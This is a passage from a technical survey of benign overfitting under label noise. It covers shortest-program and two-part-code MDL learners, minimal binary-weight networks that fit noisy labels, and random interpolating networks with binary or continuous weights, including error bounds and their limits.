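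The linear relation also depends on what the language can express. Suppose each input is an endless string of bits in which the first bit is the correct label and the rest are coin flips. Suppose every predictor in the language copies a single bit, and later bits take longer to describe. With correct labels, the shortest predictor that fits is soon the one that copies the first bit, which has zero error. If any training labels are wrong, the first bit no longer fits, so the learner must choose a later bit that happens to match all n labels. Its clean error is then 1/2 at every noise level between 0 and 1.

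Describing a lucky bit takes about n bits, or 100 bits for 100 examples. A program in a full programming language can instead patch the correct rule using about 47 bits at p = 0.1, plus a fixed overhead. For large samples the patched rule is shorter, and it keeps most of the correct rule's accuracy. Manoj and Srebro suggest a general condition of this kind, that the language must be able to encode random patterns of corrections in close to the minimum number of bits.

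Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, work out how large the rule's error can be in the worst language. Their learner minimises λ times the predictor's length plus the bits needed to list its training mistakes. As λ tends to zero, the learner fits every label if it can. Its worst-case error can then approach 1, which is worse than guessing.

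Setting λ to 1 gives the usual description length principle, which doesn't interpolate. The worst-case limiting error is then exactly 1 − 2^(−H(p)), where p is the error of the best short predictor. This matches the upper bound for the shortest program, and here the logarithmic factor is necessary. Zhu and Srebro note that the curve has infinite slope at p = 0, so no constant multiple of p bounds the error. But their worst cases require mistakes that depend on the input and a language chosen to be difficult, so they don't settle whether the factor is necessary for the shortest program.

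For λ between 0 and 1, the guarantee is better than chance only when H(p) is below λ. At λ = 0.5, this means the noise must be below about 11 per cent. If λ grows like √n, the harm disappears because the learner no longer fits the wrong labels.

### The smallest network with binary weights

Manoj and Srebro wanted to extend their result to the smallest neural network that fits the data, but their list of random functions takes far too long to compute. They needed an efficient way to generate the functions from a short stored number. Harel and colleagues built a generator that does this and fits inside a network.

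The networks take bit strings as input, and every connection has weight 0 or 1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, multiplies the sum by −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the result is positive. The correct labels come from a "teacher", a network of the same kind whose size stays fixed as n grows. Noise then flips a share p of the labels.

One part of the interpolating network copies the teacher, and a second part, 14 layers deep, reproduces the pattern of label flips. Two more layers reverse the first part's output wherever the second part outputs 1. Encoding the flips takes about nH(p) binary weights of one bit each, so the network is almost as compact as the shortest program.

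For the smallest network that fits the data at a given depth of at least 16, the limits match those for programs. With independent flips, the noisy error tends to 2p(1 − p) and the clean error tends to p. With arbitrary noise, the noisy error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(p)) in the limit, with no matching lower bound.

The sample size must be much larger than d² log d, where d is the number of input bits, and much larger than the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher. It must also be small enough that the same input rarely appears twice, since two copies could have different labels. For 100 random bits, ignoring constants and the teacher's size, the sample size can range from tens of thousands to about 10^15. The input dimension can therefore be moderate, unlike in most theorems about overfitting in networks.

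The result depends on the weights being binary, because the argument is based on counting bits. If each weight can take Q values, the cap for arbitrary noise becomes 1 − Q^(−H(p)). With four values, this cap is better than chance only for p below 11 per cent, and with 16-bit weights only for p below about 0.7 per cent. The construction uses only the values 0 and 1, so it uses little of the capacity of weights that can take many more values. A more compact construction would lower the cap.

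### A random network that fits

The smallest network is an unusual choice, so Harel and colleagues also consider a typical one. They draw every weight, bias and multiplier at random and keep the network only if it fits all the training labels. The network can have far more weights than there are examples, but when labels are flipped independently, its noisy error is still close to 2p(1 − p).

A large network behaves like a small one here because a multiplier of 0 switches a unit off, and the weights into that unit can then take any values without changing the output. Each small network that fits the data therefore corresponds to an enormous number of large ones. The share of all possible settings that fit the data is still tiny, but the weights into switched-off units don't make it smaller. The negative logarithm of that share replaces program length in the information argument. It exceeds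 nH(p) by an amount that depends on the number of units, which can be much smaller than the number of weights.

The error term for independent flips is of order √(U log(width)/n), where U is the total number of units and n is the number of examples, and the width must be well above n^(3/4). With a million examples, 16 layers of width n^(3/4) contain about 500,000 units. The error term is then above 1, ignoring its constant, so the theorem is informative only for far larger samples. Harel and colleagues point out that the limit matches the straight profiles that Mallinar and colleagues measured. However, the theorem doesn't cover networks trained by gradient methods.

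### Random networks with continuous weights

*Deep lifts*, from October 2026, extends the random draw to ReLU networks whose weights can take any value between −M and M. The networks have D layers of W units each, and the draw is uniform over all weight settings that fit every target to within a small tolerance. The paper assumes that a smaller network, with w units per layer, can compute the true function. An adversary may change m of the n targets by a bounded amount after seeing the inputs.

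The error is the probability that the network's output on a new input differs from the true function by more than the tolerance. It is thus a clean error, although the task is regression. With high probability it is at most of order

W(wD + m)/n,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the depth of the smaller network. If a share p of the targets is corrupted and the depth grows in proportion to n, the bound can be of order Wp, again up to logarithms.

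The factor W comes from switching off spare units. With continuous weights, a multiplier of exactly zero has probability zero, so the proof instead gives each spare unit a strongly negative bias and requires the weights into it from all the working units to be small. Each working unit therefore adds almost W restricted weights in the next layer. Fitting one corrupted target takes four working units, which form a narrow bump at that input, so each corrupted target adds a number of restricted weights proportional to W.

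This makes the bound weak for wide networks. With 100 units per layer, it exceeds 1 for any corrupted share above 1 per cent, even with every constant and logarithm set to 1. *Deep lifts* gives no matching lower bound, so the actual error may not grow with W. For random networks with binary weights, the limiting error doesn't depend on the width.

The guarantee also gets worse as n grows. More training inputs in the same space lie closer together, so each bump must be narrower to avoid disturbing the uncorrupted targets. The proof makes the bumps about 1/n² wide, which requires larger weights and leaves less freedom in choosing them. This multiplies each corrupted target's contribution to the bound by a factor of log n. If that factor were exactly ln n and the constant were 1, the bound for W = 20 and p = 0.001 would be 0.16 at about 3,700 examples and 0.28 at a million, and it would eventually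 pass 1. *Deep lifts* therefore states its result of order Wp for a particular sample size and not as a limit, so the result doesn't determine a noise profile.

A version for classification bounds the ordinary clean error in the same way, even when the adversary chooses which labels to change. It requires the smaller network to score the correct class above every other class by a fixed margin. The result also covers random draws that favour networks with lower cross-entropy loss, though the permitted probability of failure grows with the strength of that preference.
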